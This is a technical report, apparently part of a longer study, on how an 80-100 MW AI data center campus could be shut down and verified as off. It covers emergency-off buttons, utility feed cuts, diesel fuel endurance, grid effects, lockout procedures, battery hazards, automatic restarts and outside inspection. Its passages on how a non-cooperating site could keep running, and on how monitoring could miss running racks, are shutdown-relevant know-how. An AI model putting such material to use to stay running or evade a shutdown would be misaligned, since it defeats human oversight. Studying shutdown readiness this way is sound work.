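Turning off the invented campus this way would mean pressing 20 buttons. One person who needed five minutes to get from each button to the next would take 95 minutes. Twenty people on a conference call could do it in seconds. This would stop all 80 MW of servers, provided that every button works and disconnects any rack batteries. The generators would stay off if the buttons open only the breakers for the halls.

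An owner could instead link the buttons to a fire panel or a building control system and turn off every hall from one place. But then one mistake, or one intruder in the control system, could do the same. Operators who dislike having a single point of failure in each room are unlikely to want one for the whole campus. Some sites have no general cut-off, as firefighters found at a data center in Strasbourg in 2021.

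Pressing every button would not make the campus safe to work on. The utility feeds and switchgear would still be live, and the UPS rooms and central cooling plant might be too. Someone could also reset the system and close the breakers again, so the crew would still have to isolate each source and lock it off. Electrical Contractor's *Modernizing the Code's Structure* explains that, under the 2026 code, a button may operate a building's main disconnect but does not count as the disconnect. The code now also requires a plaque or directory beside the main disconnect that shows where to disconnect every other source of power.

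## What happens when the grid supply is cut

A utility can cut the grid supply from a control room in seconds, without needing anyone inside the data center. The computers at a conventional data center normally keep running, first on batteries and then on diesel generators. GPU halls without backup stop almost at once, while campuses that generate their own electricity may lose no power.

### How a utility opens a feed

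Utilities operate their substations through a supervisory control system, or SCADA, which links a control room to a small computer in each substation. To disconnect a data center, an operator selects the site's circuit breaker on a screen, confirms the choice and sends an open command. The substation computer sends current to the breaker's trip coil, and the contacts separate, typically in less than a tenth of a second. The operator then checks that the current through the breaker has fallen to zero.

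The operator has to open every feed. Each of the invented campus's two feeds can carry the full 100 MW, so opening only one would hardly affect the servers. *Permit CP3409BH*, from England's Environment Agency, describes how a real site with two feeds responds to a loss of supply. If one feed fails, about half of the site's twelve generators start, and the load moves to the other feed once that supply has proved reliable. If the whole grid supply fails, all twelve start. Eleven share the load, and the twelfth runs without load in case another stops.

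Many line breakers close again automatically after a fault, because most faults on overhead lines are brief. The controls normally block this after a deliberate command to open, so the feed stays dead until an operator closes the breaker, which is as quick as opening it.

### From batteries to generators

When both feeds fail, the batteries power the servers. The generator controls usually wait a second or more in case the voltage returns, then start the engines.

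Where many generators supply a common switchboard, the first one ready connects to the dead board. Every later generator has to synchronize with it. A controller adjusts the engine's speed until the generator's voltage rises and falls in step with the voltage on the board, and only then closes the breaker. Closing the breaker out of step would drive a huge current through both machines and could break a shaft.

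The load then moves to the generators. Caterpillar's *3516E (50 Hz) Diesel Generator Sets* advertises a machine of about this size that accepts its full rated load in one step. Designers still tend to add the load in blocks, because each sudden increase slows the engines and lowers the voltage, and a large enough drop would switch the UPS back to its batteries. The UPS rectifiers therefore raise their demand gradually, and the chillers restart one after another.

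| Time after the cut | What happens on the invented campus |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Both feeds go dead; batteries carry the servers; chillers stop |
| 1–3 seconds | Controls start the forty generators |
| 10–15 seconds | The first generators connect |
| 15 seconds to about 1 minute | The others synchronize and take over the servers |
| 1 minute to several minutes | Chillers restart in stages; batteries recharge |
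| 5 minutes | Batteries would be empty if no generator had started |
| 48 hours | Fuel runs out if nobody refills the tanks |

Even if the transfer took a minute, the servers would use a fifth of the energy in the batteries. A bigger danger is that too few engines start. If seven of the 40 failed, the other 33 could produce only 99 MW, and the controls would have to disconnect some of the load. Otherwise the overloaded engines would slow down until their protection tripped, and the campus could lose all of them.

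### How long the fuel lasts

Suppose the campus stores enough diesel for 48 hours. It would need to generate

100 MW × 48 h = 4,800 MWh.

Cummins' *Generator Set Data Sheet* (2023) gives preliminary figures for a 3 MW diesel generator, the size used on the campus. At full load it burns 796 liters an hour, or about 265 liters per megawatt-hour. The campus therefore needs

4,800 MWh × 265 L/MWh ≈ 1.27 million liters,

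about half an Olympic swimming pool. The manufacturer allows a tolerance of 10 percent either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1.15 to 1.4 million. An older European model in Cummins' *Generator set data sheet* (2015) burns slightly less, about 249 liters per megawatt-hour, which would bring the total down to 1.19 million.

Real sites store similar amounts. The Environment Agency's *Application Bespoke Decision Document* (2024) describes a site that generally keeps 72 hours of fuel for one group of generators and 48 hours for another. The agency's *Permit QP3706LH* describes another site, where each engine has its own 42,000-liter tank. Forty tanks of that size would run the invented campus for 63 hours.

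One of the larger diesel stores is planned for a data center at the former Didcot A power station in Oxfordshire. According to its *Non Technical Summary* (2025), the site will hold about 2.4 million liters for 129 generators, which together can burn enough fuel to produce 925 MW of heat. Diesel releases roughly 10 kWh of heat per liter, so the store would last about 26 hours with every engine at full power. It should last longer in practice because some engines are presumably spares.

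A site can run for longer than its stored fuel lasts if tankers keep refilling its tanks. The invented campus burns about 26,500 liters an hour, so a 30,000-liter road tanker would have to arrive and unload every 68 minutes, or about 21 a day. That is feasible when one site has lost its grid supply, but would be much harder in a regional blackout, when hospitals, water companies and other data centers want the same fuel. Anyone trying to shut down the campus could also stop the tankers, but the fuel already in its tanks could keep it running for up to two days.

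The fuel could last far longer if the operator turned off most of the servers. At 5 MW instead of 100 MW, the same 4,800 MWh would last 40 days. With the campus's usual overhead, 5 MW is enough for about 28 racks, or 2,000 GPUs. That is too few to continue a large training run but plenty to keep a model answering questions. If each generator has its own tank, staff could run a few generators at a time and switch to others as the tanks emptied.

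### Engines and permits

Long runs strain engines designed for short emergencies. They need oil and filter changes every few hundred hours, which staff can do one engine at a time if there are spare engines. The permitted output may also fall. Cummins rated its 2015 model at 2,400 kW for emergencies but only 1,680 kW for unlimited running at a constant load. If the same ratio applied to the campus's engines, each could supply 2.1 MW indefinitely, and all forty together could supply only 84 MW. The 2023 data sheet defines a separate rating for unlimited running in data centers, so an owner who buys engines with that rating avoids this reduction.

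Environmental permits also limit how long generators can run. At Didcot, the permit allows up to 500 hours of emergency running per calendar year. That is nearly 21 days, about ten times as long as the campus's 48-hour fuel store would last.

Virginia restricts the reasons data centers may run their generators, as well as the hours. The state has about 9,000 data center generators, and about 8,000 of them meet only an older federal emissions standard, according to *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center's Polluting Generators*, a report by Inside Climate News. Those 8,000 may run only in emergencies, which the state generally defines as sudden and reasonably unforeseeable events. In September 2025 the state's regulator issued guidance that a planned outage can also qualify. According to the National Law Review, the site must have had no more than 14 days' notice of the outage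 and must meet several other conditions.

If a utility cut a site's feeds with little warning, that would probably count as an emergency under these rules. The site could then lawfully run its diesel generators through a cut intended to stop it, unless whoever ordered the cut could also order the generators off. Permit limits also constrain only operators who obey the law or expect a fine larger than the cost of losing their servers, because a limit doesn't physically stop an engine.

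### Leaving the grid because of a dip

A data center can end up on its generators even though the grid is working. This can happen after a voltage dip, when a nearby short circuit pulls the voltage down for a fraction of a second until breakers disconnect the faulty line. Unlike in an outage, normal voltage then returns, but the data center may already have switched to backup.

The best-documented case happened in Virginia on July 10, 2024. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's grid, investigated it. According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line at about 7 p.m. and caused a permanent short circuit. The breakers disconnected the line correctly, but they were set to close again automatically three times at each end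 of the line, and each attempt reconnected the fault. Nearby customers therefore had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Each dip lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, with voltage falling to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

About 1,500 MW of data center demand left the grid, though the utility had not disconnected any of the sites. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* puts the number of sites at 60.

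Many of the sites disconnected from the grid because their controls counted the dips. A battery UPS normally returns the servers to the grid after a single dip, but NERC found that some owners also use a counter, typically set to three dips in a minute. When the count reaches that limit, the site moves to backup and stays there until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, at which point about 1,260 MW of load disconnected and did not return for hours.

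Some sites instead had rotary UPS units, which store energy in a heavy spinning flywheel and use a clutch to start a diesel engine. These units switch to the engine after a single dip, and staff usually have to return the load to the grid manually.

Both designs make sense for a single site. Repeated dips may be a sign that a longer outage is coming, and an owner would rather be on diesel before it starts. But when dozens of sites in one county use similar settings, one broken line can make them all disconnect from the grid at the same time. Nobody had planned the interaction between the breakers' reclosing attempts and the data centers' counters.

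### The larger event of July 2026

Two years later, the same kind of event removed more than twice as much demand from the grid. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia out of service. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of a dozen other states, reports that 2,970 MW of data center load switched to backup. This raised the voltage on the network, and the higher voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect.

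Henry's earlier figure of roughly 3,000 MW therefore fits only the first wave. PJM puts the total loss at about 3,800 MW, and total demand on its system fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, and PJM does not explain why this sum is higher. Some load may have returned between the waves, or other demand may have risen.

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, blamed the settings at the data centers. The line fault had cleared normally, and in Bernabeu's view the sites were "too sensitive" and disconnected too early. Another loss of about 1,500 MW had occurred in the same area in February 2025.

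Regulators are writing rules to keep sites connected through dips. Six days before the July event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for computing loads by the end of 2026. PJM (2026) announced its own proposed connection requirements on September 8. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that both organizations sent proposals to the commission in November. NERC's minimum requirements for riding through abnormal voltage and frequency are not due until 2027.

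The Virginia events are good evidence that large numbers of data centers can switch to backup at once, but weaker evidence about what happened to the computers. NERC learned from the owners that the sites had moved their load to backup, and PJM says the same of 2026. Both organizations study the grid, so their accounts might leave out a hall that lost some of its servers during the switch.

### Days on diesel in Loudoun County

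In both events, the grid was still available for sites to reconnect. A substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia, cut the supply for longer in the summer of 2025. The state's environmental regulator said the data centers served by the substation used backup power for "several days" in late June and early July, according to The BayNet, a Maryland news site. Mike Turner, a county supervisor, told Inside Climate News that the diesel generators ran for four or five days.

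That is longer than the 24 to 72 hours of fuel that ABB gives as typical, so some sites probably took deliveries. Their halls may also have been partly empty, which would have made the fuel last longer. No public record shows how many sites were involved or whether any failed, so the fire shows that sites can run for days without grid power, but not how reliably they can do so.

Loudoun is unusually well equipped for this. The state has permitted 5,447 data center generators in the county, with a combined capacity of more than 13.6 GW, or about 2.5 MW each. But few of them have been tested for that long. A study for Virginia's legislature, quoted by Inside Climate News, found that most operators had zero to two minor outages per site in the previous two years, nearly all lasting one to five hours.

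The federal government also treats data centers' backup generators as a resource for the grid. Spotlight PA (2026) reported in July that the Energy Department had issued six emergency orders since May allowing PJM to move data centers onto their own generators when power was short. The department gave similar permission to the Southwest Power Pool, which operates from Montana to Louisiana. These authorizations don't prove that the generators ran, but they suggest that officials expected the computers to stay on during the switch.

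### When the backup failed in Oregon

On November 2, 2023, a data center near Hillsboro, Oregon, lost grid power, its generators and its batteries within about twenty minutes. The colocation company Flexential ran the building, and one of its largest tenants was Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic and security for other companies' websites. *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* (Prince, 2023), by Cloudflare's chief executive, reconstructs the events.

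At 08:50 UTC, unplanned utility maintenance cut one of the building's feeds. Flexential started its ten generators and, unusually, ran them alongside the remaining feed. At about 11:40, current escaped to earth (a ground fault) at a 12,470-volt utility transformer on the site. The protection equipment shut off the remaining feed as designed, but it also shut down all ten generators.

The UPS batteries should have lasted about 10 minutes. Cloudflare's equipment began to fail after 4 minutes, and by 12:01 the batteries had run out and every tenant had lost power. Employees told Cloudflare that three things delayed the restart. Someone had to reach the generators and restart them by hand. The building's electronic access system was off because it had no battery backup. The night shift consisted of security guards and one technician who had been in the job for a week.

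The generators were running again at 12:48, more than an hour after the fault. Cloudflare still had no power, because the breakers that fed its servers were faulty and Flexential did not have enough replacements. Flexential finished replacing them and restored both feeds by 22:48. Cloudflare then had to rebuild its servers' software, and full service did not return until November 4.

Prince calls part of this account informed speculation, and Flexential had not confirmed the cause when he wrote it. Cloudflare was also an unhappy customer with its own failures to explain, including services that depended on this one building. The battery times are more reliable because Cloudflare could see its own equipment losing power.

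The building's design had Tier III certification, but a single fault disabled two power sources that were supposed to back each other up. Shared causes of failure like this can make a second power path less useful than it looks. Cloudflare's *Major data center power failure (again)* (2024) reports another major power outage at the same site less than five months later.

A utility trying to turn a site off could not count on this happening again. An ordinary open command creates no ground fault, so it would not cause the protection to stop the generators. Even if the invented campus's batteries also lasted only 40 percent of their rated time, they would run for 2 minutes and the generators would start in 15 seconds, so the servers would go off only if the generators also failed.

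### Why the grid reacts when a large load disappears

Whether a site loses power or switches to diesel generators, the grid no longer has to supply it. Generation has to match demand from moment to moment, because the grid stores very little energy. When demand suddenly falls, the turbines still receive the same steam, gas or water, and the surplus energy makes them spin faster. This raises the frequency of the alternating current above its normal level, which is 60 cycles a second (60 Hz) in North America.

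How fast it rises depends on the size of the grid. In the first moments, before any power station responds, the rate is roughly

60 Hz × lost demand ÷ (2 × H × generating capacity),

where H is the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could supply their full rated output from their stored motion alone. Take H as 4 seconds and the lost demand as 1,000 MW. On a grid with 500,000 MW of generators running, the frequency rises by 0.015 Hz per second, which leaves plenty of time to respond. On an isolated grid with 5,000 MW it rises by 1.5 Hz per second, and within a second or two generators might start disconnecting to protect themselves.

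Virginia is on a grid that covers most of eastern North America. In July 2024, the grid's frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz after the loss of 1,500 MW of load and returned to normal in about four minutes. If the frequency started at exactly 60 Hz and the effect is proportional, losing 1,000 MW of load would raise it by about 0.03 Hz and losing 3,800 MW by about 0.12 Hz. Losing the invented campus's 100 MW would raise it by only about 0.003 Hz.

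Voltage is more of a local problem. Current flowing through a line lowers the voltage at the far end, so utilities connect banks of capacitors near large loads to hold it up. When the load disappears, the capacitors are still connected, and the voltage rises above normal. In 2024 it reached 107 percent of normal, or about 246 kV on a 230 kV line, until operators switched capacitors off. According to the trade magazine POWER, some power stations may also be at their minimum output already when the demand disappears, and can't go lower without shutting down.

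Reports differ on how serious these events were. Data Center Dynamics called the 2024 event a near miss that could have led to widespread blackouts. NERC found that neither frequency nor voltage reached a level that threatened reliability, and its measurements support that view. In 2026 PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes, and the standard allows 30. But the second wave is more worrying than the frequency because it showed that data centers leaving the grid can cause others to leave.

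### Why a gradual reduction is safer

If the site cooperates, its staff can reduce the load before the utility opens the breakers. A reduction of 1,000 MW spread over an hour is about 17 MW a minute, which a single fast gas turbine could follow. Grid operators can lower the output of power stations and switch off capacitors as the load falls. The site's staff also have time to save checkpoints, shut down the servers and leave the cooling running. By the time the utility opens its breakers, they carry almost no current.

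This is harder if the site's operator does not cooperate. The utility controls only its own breakers, so it can at best open the feeds one at a time, and the remaining feeds may pick up the load. In an emergency it could open all the feeds at once. PJM's recovery from the loss of 3,800 MW suggests that its grid could probably absorb the sudden loss of a single gigawatt campus. It would be riskier to cut off many sites in the same area at once, or one very large site on a small grid.

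Grid operators also have to manage the load's return. If thousands of megawatts come back at once, demand jumps ahead of supply, and both frequency and voltage fall. The sites that disconnected in 2024 reconnected without serious trouble, but NERC advises grid operators to include limits on how fast large customers can reconnect in their agreements with them. After the feed is restored, a site whose controls require a manual return will keep running on diesel until someone switches it back to the grid.

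## Isolating a whole site and proving it is dead

A conventional data center keeps running on diesel generators when the grid supply is cut, so a crew has to shut down the whole site in person. The crew must find every source of power, disconnect it, lock it off and then test the equipment for voltage. Electricians routinely follow these steps before working on a single machine or switchboard, but on a campus the steps have to be repeated at many more points.

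### What the rules require

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has two lockout rules that apply to data centers. The general one, *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, sets a sequence: learn what energy the equipment holds, shut it down in an orderly way, isolate it, attach the locks, deal with stored energy, and verify the result. Under this rule, equipment counts as energized if it is connected to an energy source or contains stored energy.

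A separate rule covers shock hazards from a building's own wiring. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Selection and use of work practices* (2022) requires workers to disconnect a circuit from all its electrical sources. If nobody has locked or tagged a circuit, they must treat it as live, even if it is switched off. Utility crews follow their own rules in substations that only the utility controls.

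Neither rule allows a push button to serve as the isolating device. A button only signals another device to act, and a fault or a second signal could reverse that action. An isolating device, such as a manually operated breaker, a disconnect switch or a valve, physically blocks the energy. Emergency power-off buttons and shutdown commands can therefore start the isolation but not complete it.

Under NFPA 70E, a standard for electrical safety at work, the goal is an "electrically safe work condition". The definition quoted in EC&M's *NFPA 70E* covers disconnection, locks or tags, a test for voltage and, if necessary, temporary grounding. Brooks's *NFPA 70E* breaks the work into nine steps, starting with the drawings.

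### Finding every source

Electricians work from a one-line diagram, a simplified drawing of how power flows through a site. Brooks, an electrical engineer, says updating these diagrams after every small change is tedious but essential for safety. The Daily Reporter (2025) warns crews to look for solar panels as well as generators and batteries.

The main sources on the invented campus are two utility feeds, forty generators and forty UPS batteries. Each generator also has a starting battery, and the alarm system and network closets may have their own small UPS units. The switchgear has a control battery, often 125 V, that powers the breakers' trip coils. The crew should isolate this battery last, because without it the breakers might not open during a fault.

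A generator that the crew has overlooked is more dangerous after the servers have stopped. If a single 3 MW generator were connected to the full 100 MW load, its protection would trip almost at once. If it supplied only a few lights and controls, it could run for days and energize switchboards that the crew believed were dead. So the crew has to compare the drawings with the equipment, for example by counting the engines in the yard. At Colossus 2, the permit listed different turbines from the ones that were running.

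Employers have to audit each lockout procedure regularly, and *2027 NFPA 70E Update* (Phillips, 2026) gives a maximum of one year between audits. If a site has never had a full shutdown, though, an auditor can review the procedure for one only on paper.

### Stopping the load and blocking the generators

The crew stops the load first because a switch that opens while carrying current draws an arc between its contacts. Staff save checkpoints, shut down the servers, and leave the cooling on for several more minutes.

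Next, the crew stops the generators from starting automatically. Cummins' *Quick Start Guide Operator* (2017) explains that in Auto mode a remote device, such as a transfer switch, starts and stops the engine. Pressing Off disables this mode and immediately stops a running engine, but anyone at the panel can press Auto again.

An emergency stop is harder to undo. A US code rule, reproduced by the electrical equipment maker Leviton, requires a remote stop switch on most generators above 15 kW. According to The Building Code Forum, the shutdown control must disable every circuit that could start the engine, and someone must reset it by hand. *Power topic #6002* (Olson, 2007) shows a stop switch that also accepts a lock.

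The crew can also remove the energy that cranks the engine. *Important Safety Instructions* (2022), a generator manual, lists the steps in order: pressing the off button, disconnecting the battery charger, and removing the battery cables, negative first. Some large engines start on compressed air instead, and for those the crew has to shut off and vent the air supply.

Cutting the wire that carries the start signal could start the generator. Ahmed's *Remote Start Circuit Integrity* discusses code rules for this wiring on fire pumps and emergency systems. Controls built to those rules start the engine if the wire breaks. Many data center generators are not covered by these rules, but a crew could not tell that by looking at the wire.

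A stopped generator can still have voltage at its terminals if it shares a switchboard with others. Olson explains that this is why the code lets an engine-stop control serve as the generator's disconnect only where the generator cannot run in parallel with another. The crew on the invented campus therefore has to open and lock forty generator breakers as well as forty stop switches.

At a campus with its own gas turbines, the crew also closes and locks the fuel valves. OSHA accepts a plate bolted across the pipe as a lockout device. Large turbines may need oil pumped through their bearings for hours after they stop, so power to the oil pumps has to stay on longer than power to the rest of the site.

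### Disconnecting and locking the supplies

A utility operator can open both feeds remotely, but could also close them again remotely. A utility crew therefore also opens a disconnect switch beside each breaker, leaving a visible gap in the circuit, and locks the switch open. The site's staff also isolate and lock their own incoming breakers. Many of these are draw-out breakers, which slide out of the cabinet on rails. The Daily Reporter advises checking that someone has drawn the breaker out, since one that is only open can still close.

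The crew then turns off each UPS module and opens its input, bypass, output and battery breakers. In systems with several modules, *Shutdown Procedure*, part of a UPS manual, requires completing each step on every module before starting the next step. Otherwise a running module could feed the shared output.

Each isolating device gets a lock and a tag. On the invented campus that means at least 122 of each: two for the feeds, eighty for the generators' breakers and stop switches, and forty for the UPS batteries. If a device cannot take a lock, the electrical rule allows a tag plus one more safeguard, such as removing part of the circuit. Workers normally put the keys in a box, and each person on the job adds a personal padlock to it, so nobody can reach the keys until the last worker has finished.

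The crew also has to plan for the systems that will lose power. The federal rule lists disabled alarms and lost lighting among the added hazards that can justify leaving a circuit on. The crew will probably need portable lights, radios and someone watching for fire, because the site's own systems may be off.

### Testing for voltage

Opening a breaker does not prove that the equipment beyond it is dead. The drawing may be wrong, a breaker contact may have stuck closed, or another source may supply the same equipment. *Electrical Safety*, the safety rules of the US research agency NIST, requires workers to test between each pair of phases and from each phase to ground. They check the meter on a known live source of the same voltage, test the isolated circuit, then check the meter again. The second check catches a meter that failed during the test and may have shown zero on a live conductor.

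A fully de-energized site may have no live outlet for checking that the meter works, so the crew has to bring a portable voltage source. Above 1,000 V, workers may use a detector that senses voltage without touching the conductor. A draft of the 2027 edition of NFPA 70E (NFPA, 2024) notes that such detectors need a minimum voltage to work, so they can show only that there is no detectable voltage.

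A voltage test can also miss a dangerous current. Phillips gives the example of a current transformer, a device that measures the current in a large conductor. Its output circuit may have very little voltage but still carry enough current to injure someone. In such cases, the new edition requires a further test, such as one for current.

After the tests, the crew may clamp heavy cables from the conductors to ground. If someone then closes the wrong breaker, the current flows to ground and the breaker should trip. The crew must remove these cables before restoring power, or they will cause a short circuit.

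### Two orders on the invented campus

The crew can block the generators before or after the utility cuts the grid supply. To compare the two orders, suppose a prepared crew has ten pairs of electricians, up-to-date drawings, a rehearsed plan and someone who can shut down the servers remotely. An unprepared crew has two pairs, old drawings and nobody with a server login. No single control stops every generator, and there are 100 points to test. The times below are assumptions, not measurements from a real shutdown.

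| Task | Prepared crew | Unprepared crew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the drawings, keys and sources | Done in advance | 2 hours |
| Stop the servers | 10 minutes, then 10 more of cooling | Not possible by command |
| Block one idle generator | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Stop and block one running generator | 5 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Disconnect one UPS module and its battery | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
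| Draw out and lock one breaker | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Test one point | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |

Each pair works on its share of the equipment, and both crews do the battery, lock and test stages one after another. The resulting times below are in hours and minutes from the start.

| Milestone | Prepared, generators first | Prepared, grid first | Unprepared, generators first | Unprepared, grid first |
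| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both feeds open | 0:20 | 0:00 | 3:40 | 0:00 |
| Servers off | 0:10 | 0:10 | 3:45 | About 2:35 to 4:45 |
| All generators blocked | 0:08 | 0:40 | 3:40 | 4:40 |
| UPS batteries disconnected | 0:40 | 1:00 | 7:00 | 8:00 |
| Breakers locked | 1:05 | 1:25 | 10:30 | 11:30 |
| Voltage tests finished | 2:05 | 2:25 | 18:50 | 19:50 |

Cutting the grid first takes the prepared crew only 20 minutes longer, because stopping an engine takes longer than preventing it from starting. The servers go off at the same time either way, since someone shuts them down by command. The bigger difference is the risk to the crew, who have to work among hot, loud machines if the grid goes first and up to forty engines start. The campus also stays powered for longer. With the servers off, its remaining load is at most 20 MW, which seven generators can carry, so the crew has to stop 34 of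 the forty before power runs short.

If the crew blocks the generators first, only the batteries can still supply power once the feeds open. This leaves the campus without long-term backup while the crew works, so a grid failure during those minutes would cut short an orderly shutdown. The batteries should still last long enough to save a checkpoint.

The unprepared crew cannot shut down the servers by command, so the servers keep computing until the power fails. If the crew blocks the generators first, the servers run for five minutes after the grid feeds are disconnected. If the crew cuts the grid first, the outcome is harder to predict. Stopping the seventh generator, about half an hour after the search ends, leaves the other 33 unable to supply the full load. If those generators trip, the batteries run out about five minutes later. If the controls instead disconnect load in stages, some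 servers could run until the last generator stops.

Preparation matters far more than the order. It shortens the whole job from about 19 hours to two, mostly because the prepared crew has five times as many people. Even the unprepared crew's times may be too short. The Oregon data center that lost power in 2023 had one technician on its night shift, and cutting the power during the 2021 fire in Strasbourg took hours.

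The right target also depends on why the site is being shut down. Someone who only wants to stop an AI model could finish after ten minutes, when the servers are off. A repair crew also needs the tests that prove the site is dead, which take about half of the prepared crew's time.

### What stays charged

Rosewater (2023) writes in *Reducing Risk in the Design of Batteries*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper, "Batteries cannot be deenergized." Opening a breaker disconnects a battery from the UPS, but the chemical reaction inside the battery still produces voltage.

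The battery model in C&C Power's *TBC48 Battery Cabinet with 12XE1040-FR Batteries* (2025), a permit file from Washington state, shows how much voltage remains. It has 240 cells in a row, called a string, each at about 2.27 V while on charge, which puts about 545 V between the two ends. One string can deliver about 250 kW for five minutes, so the invented campus would need around 320 strings to power its 80 MW of servers for that long.

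Workers can lower the risk by splitting a string into shorter segments. Rosewater recommends switches partway along any battery above 100 V, so that no segment exceeds that voltage. A 545 V string needs five breaks to make six segments. Splitting all 320 strings would take 1,600 breaks, so a crew would probably split only the batteries it planned to work on.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Reducing Risk and Keeping Battery Workers Safe* calls the result a "lower risk" condition and does not claim that the battery is dead. The 2027 edition of NFPA 70E has a new section on establishing this condition, according to Builder's Book's *NFPA 70E, Standard for Electrical Safety in the Workplace*. The new edition also calls for a second person trained in emergency response when someone has to work on live equipment under a permit that requires shock or arc protection, according to Rice's *NFPA 70E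 2027*. Disconnecting large batteries is dangerous enough to justify these precautions. A 2025 fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, began during work on UPS batteries.

Capacitors hold much less energy but can deliver it very quickly. Schneider Electric's *Electrical Safety*, a UPS manual, tells workers to wait five minutes after disconnecting the grid supply and batteries before opening the cabinet. The wait is enough only if the discharge circuit works, so workers still have to test. Supercapacitors, which some designs use to smooth an AI load, need more care. NFPA's draft warns that they can regain a charge after being discharged, even with nothing connected. Its remedy for stored supercapacitors is to join the terminals with a conductor.

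Power can also flow backward from a source that the crew thought was downstream, which electricians call backfeed. For example, a UPS might feed its output back through its input if an electronic switch failed. Transformers make backfeed worse because they work in both directions. If a generator or UPS puts 480 V on the low-voltage side of a campus transformer, the high-voltage side can rise to its normal 34.5 kV. Schneider Electric requires warning labels about backfeed on isolators installed away from some UPS systems. The federal rule requires workers to test for backfeed and for voltage induced by nearby live lines.

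### Why waiting for the batteries is unreliable

Cutting every other source and waiting for the batteries to run down can be slow. On the invented campus it takes about five minutes with the servers at full load, but it could take hours once they are off, partly because the load is smaller and partly because a lead-acid battery delivers more energy when it discharges slowly.

Nispel, in *Important Considerations When Reducing the Run-Times of VRLA UPS Batteries*, identifies this effect as Peukert's law. During a fast discharge, the acid inside the plates runs low before fresh acid can reach it, and more energy turns to heat. The C&C Power file gives figures for one battery cell, which can supply 1,040 watts for 5 minutes or 560 watts for 15 minutes:

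1,040 W × (5 ÷ 60) h ≈ 87 Wh

560 W × (15 ÷ 60) h = 140 Wh

Reducing the load by a little under half triples the battery's runtime. The same cell delivers about 258 Wh when drained over ten hours, assuming an average of 2 V. Small UPS units follow the same pattern. *T1kVA and T1.5kVA Tower Uninterruptible Power Supplies* lists runtimes of 4 minutes at full load, 13 at half load and 42 at one-fifth.

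Suppose the campus's UPS systems still supply 4 MW to network equipment, controls and idle machines after most servers have stopped. Dividing the 6.7 MWh of rated energy by 4 MW gives a runtime of 1.7 hours. Estimating from the battery's figures for slower discharge gives about four hours, before subtracting the UPS's own losses. The energy that lithium-ion batteries deliver depends much less on discharge speed, so the simple division is more accurate for them.

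Age shortens how long the batteries last, but by an uncertain amount. C&C Power estimates that one bank would carry 1,250 kW for 6 minutes 45 seconds when new and 4 minutes 9 seconds at the end of its life. But Nispel estimates that an old battery that lasted five minutes when new may last less than a minute and a half. A crew can't predict when the batteries will run out without knowing their age and the remaining load.

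Even then the batteries are not safe to touch. The UPS in the permit file stops drawing power at 1.67 V per cell to protect the battery. Across 240 cells that leaves

240 × 1.67 V ≈ 400 V,

and the voltage rises again once the load is gone.

### How a site turns itself back on

A site that is off but not locked out can restart without anyone deciding to restart it. If a feed comes back, the transfer switches may move the load to it. If a generator controller is still in Auto, its engine may start as soon as the controls stop detecting grid power. Many large breakers also close by releasing a spring, which stays charged after control power is lost. Brooks advises releasing that spring. Drawing the breaker out prevents it from completing the circuit.

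Some UPS units automatically turn their output back on when their input power returns. Most servers have a setting that determines whether they then stay off, turn on, or return to their last state. With the third option, a server stays off if it was shut down properly but restarts if it lost power while running. An abrupt power cut is therefore more likely than an orderly shutdown to lead to an unplanned restart.

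The AI job can also restart, because Kubernetes normally restarts failed programs and Slurm can put an interrupted job back in the queue. To prevent this, administrators can cancel the jobs, stop the scheduler from launching new ones and set the servers to stay off. These steps help prevent accidental restarts, but anyone with the right credentials can reverse them, so the locks are still necessary.

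People cause restarts as well. A manager may want the site back, or a new shift may not know that someone is still working inside a cabinet. The federal rule requires a crew to remove its tools and grounding cables, warn everyone nearby, and check by eye that everyone is clear before restoring power. The person who attached a lock must normally remove it or supervise its removal. If that person has left, someone else may remove it only after the employer has confirmed the absence, and the employer must tell the worker before their next shift.

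### Checking from outside

An outsider, such as a regulator, might need to check an owner's claim that a site is off. The quickest evidence is the utility's meter. A reading of zero on every feed shows that the site is drawing nothing from the grid. But the meter would also read zero if the campus were running on its forty generators, and an off-grid site has no such meter. Gas meters and fuel deliveries help show whether a site is generating its own power, though stored diesel could run the campus for two days without a delivery.

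A small reading is harder to interpret. If the invented campus drew 5 MW, the power could be going to cooling, lights and idle servers, or to about 28 racks still running a model. Meters inside the buildings could distinguish the two, but the operator owns them.

Thermal images show where heat leaves the buildings, whatever the power source. US Landsat satellites provide free images, but each thermal measurement covers an area about 100 meters across, and each satellite returns only every 16 days. An aircraft or drone can pick out individual chillers and exhaust stacks. Satellite and aerial images could both miss a few racks still running in a large building, especially if the site cools by evaporating water, which carries heat away without making the equipment look very hot. A site may also stay warm for hours after it shuts down.

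Thermal images cannot show whether batteries are charged. According to the C&C Power file, six strings that can carry 1,250 kW for several minutes give off only about 113 watts while on charge, about as much as an incandescent bulb. A locked-out campus could therefore look the same from the air as one ready to restart.

Exhaust and noise are good signs that engines are running, and neighbors often notice them first. But a 5 MW load needs only two 3 MW generators, which are much less obvious than forty, and clean exhaust may be visible only to a thermal camera. Cold stacks show that the engines are not running at that moment, though the engines could be carrying the load 15 seconds later. Servers on grid or battery power produce no exhaust.

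Only an inspection inside the site can confirm that it is isolated. Inspectors can compare the drawings with the equipment, see which breakers workers have drawn out and locked, and watch the voltage tests. They could still miss a source that is not on the drawings. If one of the campus's 100 points were live and inspectors tested ten at random, they would have a 10 percent chance of finding it.

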